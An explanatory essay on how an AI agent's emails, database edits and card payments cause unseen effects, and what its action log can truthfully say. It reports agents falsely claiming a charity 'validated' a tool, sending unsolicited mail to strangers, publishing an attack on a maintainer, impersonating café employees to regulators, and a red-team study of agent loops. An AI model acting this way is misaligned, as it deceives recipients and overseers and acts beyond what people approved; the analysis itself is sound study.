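After moving an event, the agent can read it again and see each guest's response, but the response has no date. A guest who shows as "accepted" a minute after the move may have accepted before it, so the response is weak evidence that the guest agreed to the new time.

The recipients' mail systems record whether a filter removed the message, whether the attached file moved the calendar entry, and who belongs to the client's distribution list. None of this reaches the agent unless a guest replies or the client's company shares its records. When the call returns, the agent can truthfully write for line (a) only that it moved the event to Friday, that it asked Google to email all 12 guests, and that Google did not report whether the emails went out. If the agent didn't set the notification level, the second statement should read "Google's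 default is to email all guests".

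## Replies and other human reactions to an agent's messages

A guest's calendar may update to Friday automatically, but when a person handles the caterer's bookings, the catering changes only if that person reads the agent's email and acts on it, and the agent finds out only if someone tells it.

A message that a person reads can have four kinds of effect. It takes the reader's time. It discloses information through its text and the names of the other recipients. It may lead the reader to believe something or feel committed to something, such as serving lunch on Friday. The reader may also act on it. The agent is more likely to learn about some of these effects than others.

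| Effect | Sign the agent might see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | A complaint or a request for clarification | Time spent by people who read the message and say nothing |
| Information disclosed | A reply that mentions it | Whom the reader told, and what the reader worked out from it |
| Belief or commitment formed | A reply that accepts or repeats a date | A belief that the reader never states |
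| Action taken in response | A confirmation or a cancellation | Anything the reader does before replying, or without replying |

A bounce, the automatic notice that a message could not be delivered, suggests that nobody read the message. Silence is much harder to interpret, because the recipient may have deleted the message unopened, spent ten minutes checking it, or acted on it and seen no need to answer.

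### 300 emails and a few dozen readers

The best-documented cases come from AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. The project gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals such as reducing poverty. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that in two weeks of 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and a daily puzzle game. The models had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

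A manifest listing each of these emails would have overstated the number of people contacted by a factor of perhaps five to ten. When the programmer Simon Willison quoted the organisers' post that December, it said that the agents "sent" about 300 emails. It now says that they "attempted to send" them.

Only one charity, Heifer International, replied about the benefits tool. Two of its representatives wrote to two different agents, and both said no. One of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew over tens of emails. Eventually Claude Opus 4.1, which had received the other refusal and understood it, wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". So even when an agent gets a reply, a manifest that paraphrases it can be badly wrong, and quoting the reply would avoid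 this.

The false claims may also have affected what other charities believed about Heifer, which wasn't a party to those emails. Few emails arrived, so few people can have read the claims, but a reader who believed them had no particular reason to reply to say so. These models are now about a year old, and Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones. That should reduce false beliefs, but recipients may still not want the emails, even if they are truthful.

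### The thank-you note to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the organisers asked the agents to do "random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the steps from the project's public logs. To find Pike's email address, the agent added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which makes the page show the author's email. It logged the task as complete about six minutes after logging this discovery.

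The agent confirmed that Gmail displayed "Message sent", that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages, and that the new email was at the top. This is good evidence of the direct effect, and better than many agents collect.

Pike posted about the email on the social network Bluesky, writing, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." The agent could not have learned of his reaction by checking its Sent folder. Programmers then discussed the incident on two large forums. Some mistakenly blamed Anthropic because the email was signed with the name of its model, though Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment.

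Another agent sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, with "no reply needed" in the subject line. That was considerate of the staff's time, but it made the agent less likely to hear how they felt about the note.

Agents can also miss replies that arrive. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the project's agents often don't read or act on incoming email. A manifest should distinguish "no reply had arrived by noon" from "the agent did not check for replies", because the user can fix the second by opening the inbox.

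An agent's message can also affect people it wasn't sent to. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent that published a post calling Scott Shambaugh prejudiced after he blocked its code contributions to a software project he helps maintain as a volunteer. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and treat it as true. The employer might then turn him down without mentioning the post, and neither he nor the agent's operator would know that the post had affected the decision.

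### Three lawyers in one thread

In July 2026, one user reported that ChatGPT had put three lawyers it was asking for quotes into a single email thread, so that each learned of the others. The record of sent mail was accurate and complete, but it left out what mattered, which was the effect on the lawyers. One report can't show how common this mistake is.

The agent could instead have sent each lawyer a separate email with the same text. "Emailed three lawyers to ask for quotes" would be true in both cases, but each lawyer on the shared thread can tell that the client is comparing prices, and with whom. A lawyer who knows the other two firms might guess what they charge and set a price to match, or decide that the work isn't worth competing for. If one lawyer replies to everyone, the others see that quote before they send their own.

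The user may never detect any of this, because a quote that is $500 higher than it would otherwise have been looks like any other quote, and a lawyer who has lost interest looks like one who is busy. Comparing the user's mailbox before and after the task would show one new sent message, which is the correct result.

The disclosure is much easier to report than its consequences. Ordinary software can use the sent message's To and Cc lines to determine which recipients could see which others. If all the addresses are visible, each of *n* recipients learns of *n* − 1 others, which makes six disclosures for three lawyers and 132 for a message to 12 people. The manifest could include the statement "each lawyer could see the other two addresses" without any evidence from the lawyers.

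It would be better to show the user this before the agent sends the email, because a later message can't make the lawyers forget it. The software would still need help deciding when to interrupt, since colleagues planning a workshop expect to see each other's names but people bidding for the same job usually don't.

### The café in Stockholm

People are more likely to act on messages from an agent that runs a business. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent nicknamed Mona. Human baristas make the coffee, and the agent handles hiring, permits and orders. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was still open in November but had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

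The agent applied to the police for permission to put seating outside and attached a sketch it had generated without seeing the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision. When the agent makes a mistake with an order, it often sends the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. Both details come from Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes. The agent can see that the sketch was returned, but not how long an officer spent on the application. It also can't tell from a cancellation whether the supplier had already packed the order.

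Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes another mistake, in which the agent arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, so the trip was wasted. A log entry reading "delivery booked for Sunday, 5 a.m." would have been accurate but would not have shown this. The agent also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. That harm came from a message the agent didn't send, so a manifest made only from sent messages would omit it.

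PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official who believed those emails would think a named person had vouched for their contents. A manifest should include the name the agent signed, because "emailed the regulator" leaves out the detail that could mislead the official.

The agent also loses track of its own orders. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who attributes this to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent forgets placing it. An agent in that position could fail to match a supplier's reply to the message that prompted it.

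### Whether strangers should be part of the experiment

Willison objects to both projects. After the Pike email, he argued that the real problem was letting agents send unsolicited email to real people with no human review. The organisers had concentrated on the agents' factual errors, but he wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes. He thinks only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He considers the café worse, because asking suppliers to correct an agent's mistakes, or police to review its drawings, burdens them more than an unwanted email does. In his view, experimenters should keep a human in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people.

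The organisers argue that some behaviour appears only in real settings. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky argues that standard tests, which measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, can't show what an agent does with an open-ended goal and an internet connection. She calls the project's findings "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison's readers that people can observe agents running a shop or organising an event only if the agents can interact with the world. He expected the time lost to the emails to be "pretty minimal". Petersson similarly defends the café as a way to find out what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people.

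I think the defence establishes that the knowledge is valuable, but not that strangers should have to bear the burden of producing it. Binksmith may well be right about the time, since a thank-you note takes less than a minute to read. But time is only one of the four effects, and a charity that believed the claims about Heifer could have lost more than that. The total burden on recipients can also far exceed the burden on the sender. An agent once sent the writer of AI Weirdness six emails within a minute, and an agent can do that to thousands of people for almost nothing.

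The organisers have since accepted much of the criticism. They first told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and Binksmith said they probably should have done so sooner. By June 2026, agents had to submit the recipient and text of any outreach for human approval. The organisers approve it only if it would give the recipient substantial value, a rule they adopted after seeing agents overestimate that value or ignore it. Agents still don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first.

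Under this arrangement, the organisers can still see from a rejected request whom the agent wanted to contact and what it would have written. They lose only the stranger's reaction, for which they had no consent. When a request is approved, the stranger still hasn't consented, but a person has considered the stranger's interests.

The café is a harder case because a supplier has some protection that Pike lacked. A supplier can charge for late changes or drop a bad customer, but the police can't refuse to deal with an applicant for submitting careless applications.

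### What the caterer may do before replying

The workshop's caterer handles emails like the agent's as a normal part of its business, so consent is less of a worry. The four effects still apply to line (c), "Emailed the caterer about the new date".

Someone at the catering firm has to read the agent's email and check Friday's bookings. They learn that the workshop has moved, along with anything else the agent included, such as a quoted earlier exchange with a client. The wording heavily influences what they believe. "Could you do Friday instead?" invites an answer, whereas "The workshop is now on Friday" reads like an instruction that a busy caterer might simply carry out.

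Suppose the agent sends the second version at 10:00. At 10:30 the caterer turns down another client who wants Friday, and at noon buys fish for the lunch. At 13:00 the user considers moving the workshop back to Thursday and checks the manifest, which correctly shows no reply from the caterer. The user could easily conclude that nothing has happened and that changing the date again would be free. By the time the caterer confirms at 16:00, the user may have cancelled a lunch the caterer has already bought fish for.

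The manifest would have been more useful if it had included the text of the email, the time of the last check for a reply, and a warning that the caterer might already have bought food or turned down other work. The agent could also have made it less likely that the caterer would do either without the agent knowing, by asking the caterer to confirm first. That request would work better if the agent held back the $400 deposit until the caterer answered, because a caterer who receives a deposit can reasonably take it as confirmation.

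## Webhooks, automations and feedback loops

When the agent changes the workshop date in the customer database (line (b) of the log), other programs may act on the new date within seconds without anyone reading or deciding anything, whereas someone has to open the agent's message before a caterer reacts to it. The agent often can't find out which automatic effects occurred.

### How a new date reschedules a courier

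Suppose the user's company has connected three programs to its customer database. One updates invoices, one posts alerts in the sales team's chat channel, and one books a courier to deliver printed workbooks. The agent's edit would reach the courier in five steps:

1. The database replaces Thursday with Friday and answers the agent's call with "record saved".
2. It creates an event, a short record of which field changed, in which entry and when.
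3. It looks up the subscriptions for events of this kind. A subscription is a stored instruction to notify a particular program, at a particular web address, whenever such an event occurs.
4. It sends a webhook, an automatic message containing the event, to each of those addresses.
5. Each receiving program applies its own rules. The courier program finds a booking for Thursday and asks the courier company to move it to Friday.

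The agent's call ended at step 1, but the courier company's system has now changed as well. That change is a new event that may have its own subscribers, so the steps can repeat there.

| Program | What it does with the new date | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Changes the service date on the invoice | The accounting system emails the client a corrected invoice |
| Sales alerts | Posts "workshop moved to Friday" | A salesperson phones the client |
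| Courier | Moves the delivery to Friday | The courier company charges a rebooking fee |

Changing the date back to Thursday would not undo any of this. The database would treat the correction as another date change and send three more webhooks. The client might get another corrected invoice, and the courier company might charge a second fee. If an agent entered the wrong date and fixed it within a minute, all three programs would still have acted twice. The manifest should therefore list both edits, although comparing the database before and after would show only one.

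### Why the agent can't list the subscribers

The agent could try to look up the subscriptions before making the change, but services restrict who can see them. On GitHub, a program needs a separate permission to list the webhooks of a single repository (a project's store of files), according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks*. Only owners can list webhooks that cover a whole organisation, according to AprovanLabs' *List organization webhooks*, a copy of GitHub's reference text. Users, even owners, can't see webhooks that certain connected apps created, and those apps can't see webhooks they didn't create.

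These restrictions are reasonable, because a list of subscribers reveals which suppliers and internal systems a company uses. An agent that needs to change one date has no other reason to hold administrator rights, and granting them just to improve the manifest would probably not be worth the risk.

Even a full list of subscriptions would leave gaps. A subscription contains an address but not the rules of the program at that address. If all three of the company's automations run through one integration service, the database will list only one address. A program that checks the database for new dates every 15 minutes needs no subscription, so it won't be on the list. The courier company's own subscribers are listed in its own account, which even the user's administrator can't see.

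An administrator could reduce the number of effects the agent misses by describing the company's automations once, in plain language, for the agent's software to consult on every task. The description would need updating whenever someone added or changed an automation.

### When automations set one another off

Database researchers studied chains of this kind in the 1990s while building active databases, which run rules automatically when data changes. A typical rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to carry out. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, give an example with two rules. One raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance goes up, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whenever their salary goes up. If someone in that department gets a raise, the two rules will keep raising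 both amounts forever.

A triggering graph helps programmers check in advance whether rules could keep triggering each other forever. Each rule is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the action of the first can trigger the second. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the rules always stop, because a chain that never returns to an earlier rule must run out of rules. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein used the graph to analyse the rules of a database system called Starburst.

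If the graph has a cycle, the rules may or may not stop. Lee and Ling describe a rule that runs whenever a pair of numbers beginning with 1 is added to a table. The rule adds another pair, made of the old pair's second number followed by 0. It can set itself off, so the graph has a cycle. But if someone adds (1, 1), the rule adds (1, 0) and then (0, 0), and stops because (0, 0) doesn't begin with 1. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that cycles often arise naturally, when rules have to repeat until the data meets some condition. No procedure can decide for every possible set of rules whether it will stop, so practical tests are cautious and flag some harmless sets.

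Even when a set of rules eventually stops running, its result can be unpredictable. Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, also analyse whether a set of rules is confluent, meaning that it produces the same final state whatever order the rules run in. If the invoice program and the courier program both write to a "status" field, the field will keep whichever value arrived last, so a manifest's author couldn't predict the final value even if they knew both rules.

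These tests require someone to have all the rules in one place, which is rarely possible when a chain crosses companies. Suppose the courier company has a rule that sends the confirmed delivery date back to the customer's database whenever a booking changes, and someone has mistakenly connected it to the workshop date. The two companies' rules now form a cycle together, but each company could test its own rules and find nothing wrong. If the courier always delivers a day before the event, the new workshop date of Friday produces a delivery on Thursday, which the database stores as the workshop date. This moves the delivery to Wednesday, and the workshop keeps moving a day earlier on every round.

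### How many events to expect

A triggering graph doesn't show how many events one edit is likely to cause. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose that each event causes *r* further events on average. The agent's edit then causes *r* events, which cause *r*² more between them, and so on. For *r* below 1, the expected total, including the edit itself, is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

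With *r* = 0.8, the expected total is 5, so the agent's log would contain one event out of five. Raising *r* to 0.9 doubles the total to 10, so adding a few automations to an already busy system can have a large effect. At *r* = 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, although a particular chain may still die out by chance. In the workshop case, the edit sets off three programs. If every event after that causes 0.8 more on average, the expected total is 1 + 3 × 5 = 16.

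The average is a poor predictor of what a single edit will cause. If the number of further events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent random counts, and *r* is 0.8 throughout, about 45% of edits will cause nothing further. The standard deviation of the total will be 10, twice the average. An agent that has made several edits without visible consequences therefore has only weak evidence that the next one will have none.

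The formula also assumes that *r* stays the same, which it usually doesn't when people are involved. A well-known example is a 1997 mail storm at Microsoft, which Larry Osterman describes in *Me Too!* (Microsoft, 2004). A developer had created several distribution lists, each with about 13,000 mailboxes. An employee who noticed they were on one of them, "Bedlam DL3", wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Others replied to the whole list with "Me too!" or with requests to stop replying to all.

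Osterman assumes that 1,000 people replied to 13,000 mailboxes, which makes 13 million messages. If 200 of them also requested delivery or read receipts, the receipts add 2.6 million. He puts the total at about 15.5 million messages in about an hour. Part of the mail system also crashed after processing 8,000 recipients of a message, restarted, and sent it to the same 8,000 again, which made things worse. Recovery took about two days of constant work. Microsoft later added a limit on the number of recipients per message.

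On a list of that size, *r* reaches 1 if one reader in 13,000 replies to everyone each time a message arrives. It falls again when people tire of replying, but automatic responders need rules that make them stop.

### Safeguards against loops

The internet's mail standards have included such rules since Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, also known as RFC 3834. A loop can start when two correspondents both have automatic responders, such as out-of-office notices, and each responder answers the other. The standard has three main rules against this:

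- An automatic reply should carry a header field, Auto-Submitted, with the value "auto-replied". Responders should not answer any message in which that field has a value other than "no".
- A responder must not answer a message whose return address is empty, and it may leave the return address of its own replies empty.
- A notice that someone is away or too busy should not go to the same sender more than once in several days. The recommended default is seven.

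Moore's definition of a "personal responder" includes a program that analyses incoming mail and varies its response accordingly. This describes an AI agent in charge of an inbox fairly well, but the standard's rules are a poor fit for one. If the workshop agent labelled its email as automatic, a caterer's agent that followed the standard would not reply. That would prevent a loop but also the booking, so developers have a reason to leave the label off. An unlabelled email from the user's ordinary account looks as if a person wrote it. The seven-day limit doesn't help either, since it covers only notices that someone can't read or answer their mail. The standard also applies only to email, so it may not stop a loop that passes through a chat service or a database.

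A GitHub workflow is an automation that runs when something happens in a repository, so it could trigger itself by changing that repository. GitHub's safeguard against this depends on which credential made the change. *Triggering a workflow* explains that changes made with GITHUB_TOKEN, the repository's built-in credential, normally don't start new runs, with two exceptions. The workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch events always start runs. When a workflow opens, updates or reopens a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub prepares new runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

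The rule doesn't apply to a personal access token or an app's token. If an outside company receives a webhook from GitHub and writes back to the repository with its own token, the change can start the workflow again. An agent that uses its user's personal token can also start workflows.

Lambda, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, runs customers' short programs, called functions, in response to events. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes a safeguard that gives each event a hidden count of how many times it has triggered a function. When a function has run about 16 times in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. The safeguard is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions on 31 August (AWS, 2026).

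AWS's loop detection can catch loops among Lambda functions and through four other kinds of AWS service if the function uses a recent enough version of the AWS software development kit. It can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an Amazon database. The email alert can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, although a counter in AWS's monitoring tool updates immediately.

AWS puts the count in a trace header, a line of data attached to the message. An outside company that receives the message and later sends a new one has no particular reason to copy that line, so the count would restart from zero. The limit also applies to the length of a chain, not the number of branches. If a function sent two messages on every run, and each carried its own count, the function could run 65,535 times (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, for 16 rounds) before every branch reached the limit.

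A limit on an agent's own messages needs no cooperation from anyone else. For agents that answer mail without human review, Nylas warns that "a runaway loop is the failure that hurts most". It suggests stopping an agent at 50 messages an hour and 200 a day per mailbox, with a counter that the language model can't alter. It also recommends a list of permitted recipients and an off switch that works without new code. The cap would apply whether the agent was exchanging messages with a person, another company's agent or a faulty mailing list. It limits the damage from a loop but doesn't detect one, so two agents with the same cap could still exchange 400 messages a day between them.

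### Agents that answer agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed six AI agents in a live setting in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord, and most also had an email account. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The study was meant to show which failures can happen, so it gives no failure rates. It also departed from OpenClaw's security advice by letting people other than an agent's owner talk to the agent directly.

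One loop appeared without any attack. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. In active-database terms, replying did not make the rule's condition false, because an answered email was still in the inbox. The researchers eventually fixed this by restricting the agent to unread mail.

The researchers then tried to cause loops deliberately. In one test, a researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Each message called for exactly one more, so *r* was 1. The conversation turned into a project in which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

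The published accounts differ on how long this lasted. The February version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens (roughly 45,000 English words). A later version drops the token count and reports about an hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The shorter figure is probably right, because the later version links to the raw logs and the researchers have been checking the paper against them. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions* collects the proposed corrections.

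The two durations differ by a factor of more than 200, even though the researchers controlled the machines and had the logs. They had also misjudged the earlier exchange that gave them the idea for the test. The agents' owner shut Flux down because he thought the agents were stuck in an endless loop, when a user had been prompting them to continue every few messages. If people with this much access can mistake both the cause and the length of a loop, an errand agent that sees only its own half of an exchange should be cautious about describing the whole.

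The agent Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about disabling its own email program to protect a researcher's secret. An agent outside the lab then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The researchers heard about this only because outside acquaintances told them.

### Checking the date again

After changing the workshop date to Friday, the agent can wait a few minutes and read the entry again. If the courier program has stored a new booking number there, the agent has evidence of at least one automation. If the date is no longer Friday, another program or person has changed it, and the agent should tell the user before correcting it, because writing Friday again could restart the same loop.

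If the entry still looks as the agent left it, the edit has probably held, but the agent has learned almost nothing about the invoice or the courier. Line (b) could then read: "I changed the workshop date from Thursday to Friday at 10:02, and the entry still showed Friday at 10:15. I don't have permission to see which automations use this date, so could you check the invoice and any deliveries?" The agent should name the invoice and the deliveries only if it has good reason to expect automations that affect them. Otherwise, it should suggest asking the database's administrator.

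## How a purchase spreads into other parties' records

The workshop's log has "Payment approved" next to the $400 deposit (line (d)). When that response came back, the caterer had not received the money and the user's bank had not yet charged the card. Over the next few days, at least five organisations would record the payment, and the agent could read few of those records.

### Four stages of a card payment

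The five parties are the caterer, its payment processor, its bank, the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) and the user's bank, which issued the card. One company can fill more than one role. American Express, for example, is often both the network and the issuer.

| Stage | What happens | Who writes what | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user's bank agrees to the payment | All five log the amount and the answer; the user's bank also places a hold | Seconds |
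| Capture | The caterer tells its processor to collect the money | The caterer and processor mark the payment as captured | At once, or some days later |
| Clearing | The final amount passes through the network to the user's bank | The caterer's bank and the network log the final amount; the user's bank posts a charge | One or two working days |
| Settlement | The banks pay each other, and the caterer gets its share | Both banks and the network record the transfer; the processor records the payout and its fee | One to three working days |

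During authorisation, the user's bank checks that the card is valid, that the account has $400 available and that the payment doesn't look fraudulent. If the bank approves, it sends back a code and places a hold on the $400, which sets the money aside without moving it. If the caterer never captures the payment, the hold eventually expires and the user pays nothing. Some debit payments combine authorisation and clearing in one message, which leaves less time between approval and charge.

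The caterer receives less than $400 because the processor, the network and the user's bank all take fees. If these come to 3%, the caterer gets $388. The user's statement then shows $400 and the caterer's bank account shows $388 for the same deposit, and both are correct.

An agent that pays through a website or a payment tool usually gets back an order number and the word "approved". This is good evidence that the user's bank approved a $400 payment at that moment, but not that the caterer has captured the payment or will keep the order. An agent with access to the user's card account can check later whether the charge is still pending or has posted. Until it posts, line (d) could read: "Your bank approved a $400 card payment to the caterer on Monday at 10:05. The charge hasn't posted yet, so I can't confirm the final amount."

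### When the final amount is different

Some merchants ask for approval before they know the final price. A fuel pump might request a $150 hold before the driver buys $42 of fuel. A hotel might hold $700 for a $600 stay to cover the minibar, then charge $635 at checkout. An agent that booked the room would have seen an approval for $700, though the user pays $635.

If the user pays the hotel with a debit card and has $750 in the account, the hold leaves only $50 available until the bank releases it. A $90 phone bill due the next morning might fail, and the phone company might add a late fee, even though the hotel did nothing unusual. Hotel holds can last for weeks if the hotel doesn't close them. If the hotel charges the $635 as a new payment instead of completing the approved one, the hold and the charge can both reduce the balance for several days.

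The caterer's deposit is a fixed price, so the final charge should be $400. The agent can be more confident of that amount than of a hotel bill, but it is still a prediction until the charge posts.

### Records outside the payment

The deposit also changes the caterer's records. The caterer's order system opens an order, and its calendar blocks off Friday. Its stock software may reserve ingredients, and its delivery schedule may assign a van. In its accounts, the $400 is normally a debt to the customer until the caterer serves the lunch, because the caterer might have to refund it. Whether the caterer owes sales tax on a deposit depends on where it operates.

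The user's bank may add reward points once the charge posts. If the user paid by credit card, the bank also reports the account's balance to credit bureaus, usually once a month. The balance in the user's credit file may therefore include the $400, though the file doesn't list the caterer.

Fraud scoring creates records that the user seldom sees. The user's bank, the card network and the payment processor can each rate how suspicious a payment looks, and purchases by agents can score badly. Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that these purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems were built to block. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, also notes that merchants' fraud filters may stop a purchase by an agent. Even when a payment is blocked, the failed attempt can stay in several companies' fraud records and count against the next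 attempt.

### Three ways to cancel

Cancelling a payment doesn't erase it. It takes a compensating action, and each of the three kinds adds new records.

| Action | When it is possible | What it adds | When the user's balance recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | Before the payment goes to clearing, often only the same day | A cancellation next to the original approval | Within hours or several days, when the bank drops the hold |
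| Refund | After capture | A second payment in the opposite direction | Often five to ten working days |
| Chargeback | After the charge posts, generally within about 120 days under Visa's and Mastercard's rules | A dispute file, a forced repayment and usually a fee for the merchant | Sometimes within days as a temporary credit; the final result can take months |

A chargeback starts when the user asks their bank, not the caterer, to reverse the charge. The bank files the dispute through the card network, and the caterer's bank or processor takes the money back from the caterer. The caterer can then send evidence, which might include the agent's email confirming Friday. If the caterer wins, it gets the money back and the user loses any temporary credit.

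The user gets $400 back from either a refund or a successful chargeback, but the two affect the caterer differently. Card networks count the disputes against each merchant, and a merchant with too many can be fined or lose the ability to take cards. A dispute normally counts even if the merchant wins it. An agent that could get the money back either way should ask for a refund first. It should also record that it asked, because a user who doesn't know a refund is coming might dispute the charge and be paid twice.

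### Charged on Monday, refunded on Wednesday

Suppose the user is in the United States and paid with a consumer credit card. The caterer's processor captured the payment immediately and charged a $12 fee.

- **Monday:** The bank approves $400, and the caterer opens an order.
- **Tuesday:** The charge posts to the user's card. The user claims the $400 from their employer as an expense.
- **Wednesday:** The caterer's account receives $388. That afternoon, the caterer finds that it can't do Friday and issues a refund. It is too late for a void.
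- **Thursday:** The card's monthly statement closes with the $400 on it, and the bank reports that balance to the credit bureaus.
- **The following Tuesday:** The $400 refund posts and will appear on the next statement. The bank takes back the reward points.

The card account is back where it started. The caterer is $12 worse off if its processor keeps the fee on refunded payments, as many do. The user is $400 ahead if the employer pays the claim, because the refund went to the user and nobody told the employer. A manifest ending in "deposit refunded" would be true, but the user would still need to withdraw the expense claim.

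A month later, most of the records still exist.

| Who | What they hold | Duty or reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer | A cancelled order, a payment and a refund | US tax rules: generally at least three years |
| Payment processor | Both transactions, the fee and perhaps a fraud score | Contracts and network rules, partly because disputes can arrive months later |
| Caterer's bank | The $388 deposit, and a later payout reduced by $400 | The US Bank Secrecy Act: five years for deposit-account records |
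| Card network | Two cleared transactions | Its own rules |
| User's bank | A charge, a credit and two changes to the points balance | US consumer-credit rules: two years for evidence of compliance; many banks keep statements longer |
| Credit bureaus | Perhaps one monthly balance that included the $400 | No minimum for a balance like this |
| User's employer | The expense claim | The same tax rules as the caterer |
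| Agent's operator | The call log and the user's approval | Its own policy, unless a contract or law sets a period |

Retention periods differ elsewhere. A caterer registered for value-added tax (VAT) in the UK, for instance, must normally keep its VAT records for six years. A customer's request to erase personal data generally won't remove a record that the law requires a company to keep. The card's security code should be gone, however, because the card industry's security standard forbids merchants to store it after authorisation.

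### Google's signed mandates

Ordinary payment records show that someone used a card, but not whether the user told an agent to use it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 partly to fill that gap. Its signed permissions, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls mandates, would work as follows if the user were present to approve the deposit:

1. The caterer signs a description of the order and its price.
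2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the order and a Payment Mandate for the money. The second contains the payee, the amount, the card and a hash of the caterer's signed order, which ties the two together.
3. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows both to the user. Once the user approves, it signs them.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The caterer checks the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment.
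5. The processor returns a signed Payment Receipt, and the caterer returns a signed Checkout Receipt with an order number.

This arrangement limits what each party learns. The card companies can use the hash to confirm that the payment belongs to a particular order without seeing the menu.

The user can also approve limits in advance and leave. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check them against the user's limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. But a purchase can satisfy every limit and still be wrong. AP2's standard limits on an order cover the merchant, the items and their quantities, so they would allow a lunch on either Thursday or Friday unless the date is part of the item.

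If there is a dispute and all the signatures and hashes check out, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw. If the user approved an order that mistakenly described a Thursday lunch, the caterer could show that the wrong day was on the screen, but not that the user had noticed it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whose key signed the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user if the other parties trust that provider. The signature then shows that the provider vouched for the user's approval. If the user says they never approved the purchase, this is much weaker evidence of approval than a signature from a key that only the user controls.

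AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the Payment Receipt two possible statuses, "Success" and "Error", and the processor issues the receipt once it has accepted or rejected the mandate. The receipt has identifiers that could help someone find the payment later, but no field for settlement or a refund. On Wednesday night, the agent would still hold a valid receipt marked "Success" for a deposit that the caterer was already returning. The specification also leaves retention and dispute handling to others, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will still have the mandates when the user needs them.

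A refund may not restore an agent's permission to spend the money again. AP2 lets a user set a total budget for repeated payments. Each approved amount counts towards that budget, and the budget rule has no step for subtracting refunds. If an agent with a $1,000 budget made a $400 purchase that was later refunded, it would still have only $600 left to spend.

### Allowances and agent signatures

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol records permission as a spending allowance attached to a payment token. In the sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance covers one payment of up to $100 to one merchant, in one checkout session and before a set time. The request must also include at least one fraud signal. The allowance limits what an agent can do with the token, but none of its fields contains the user's signature.

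Companies do sign the messages they exchange. Checkout.com is a processor that supports the scheme, and its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference requires an HMAC-SHA256 signature, which is made with a secret that sender and receiver share. The processor can be confident that the request came from the AI platform, but the signature doesn't prove this to an outsider, because the processor could have produced the same one. AP2's signatures use a private key that only the signer should hold, so they are better evidence in a dispute between the two companies.

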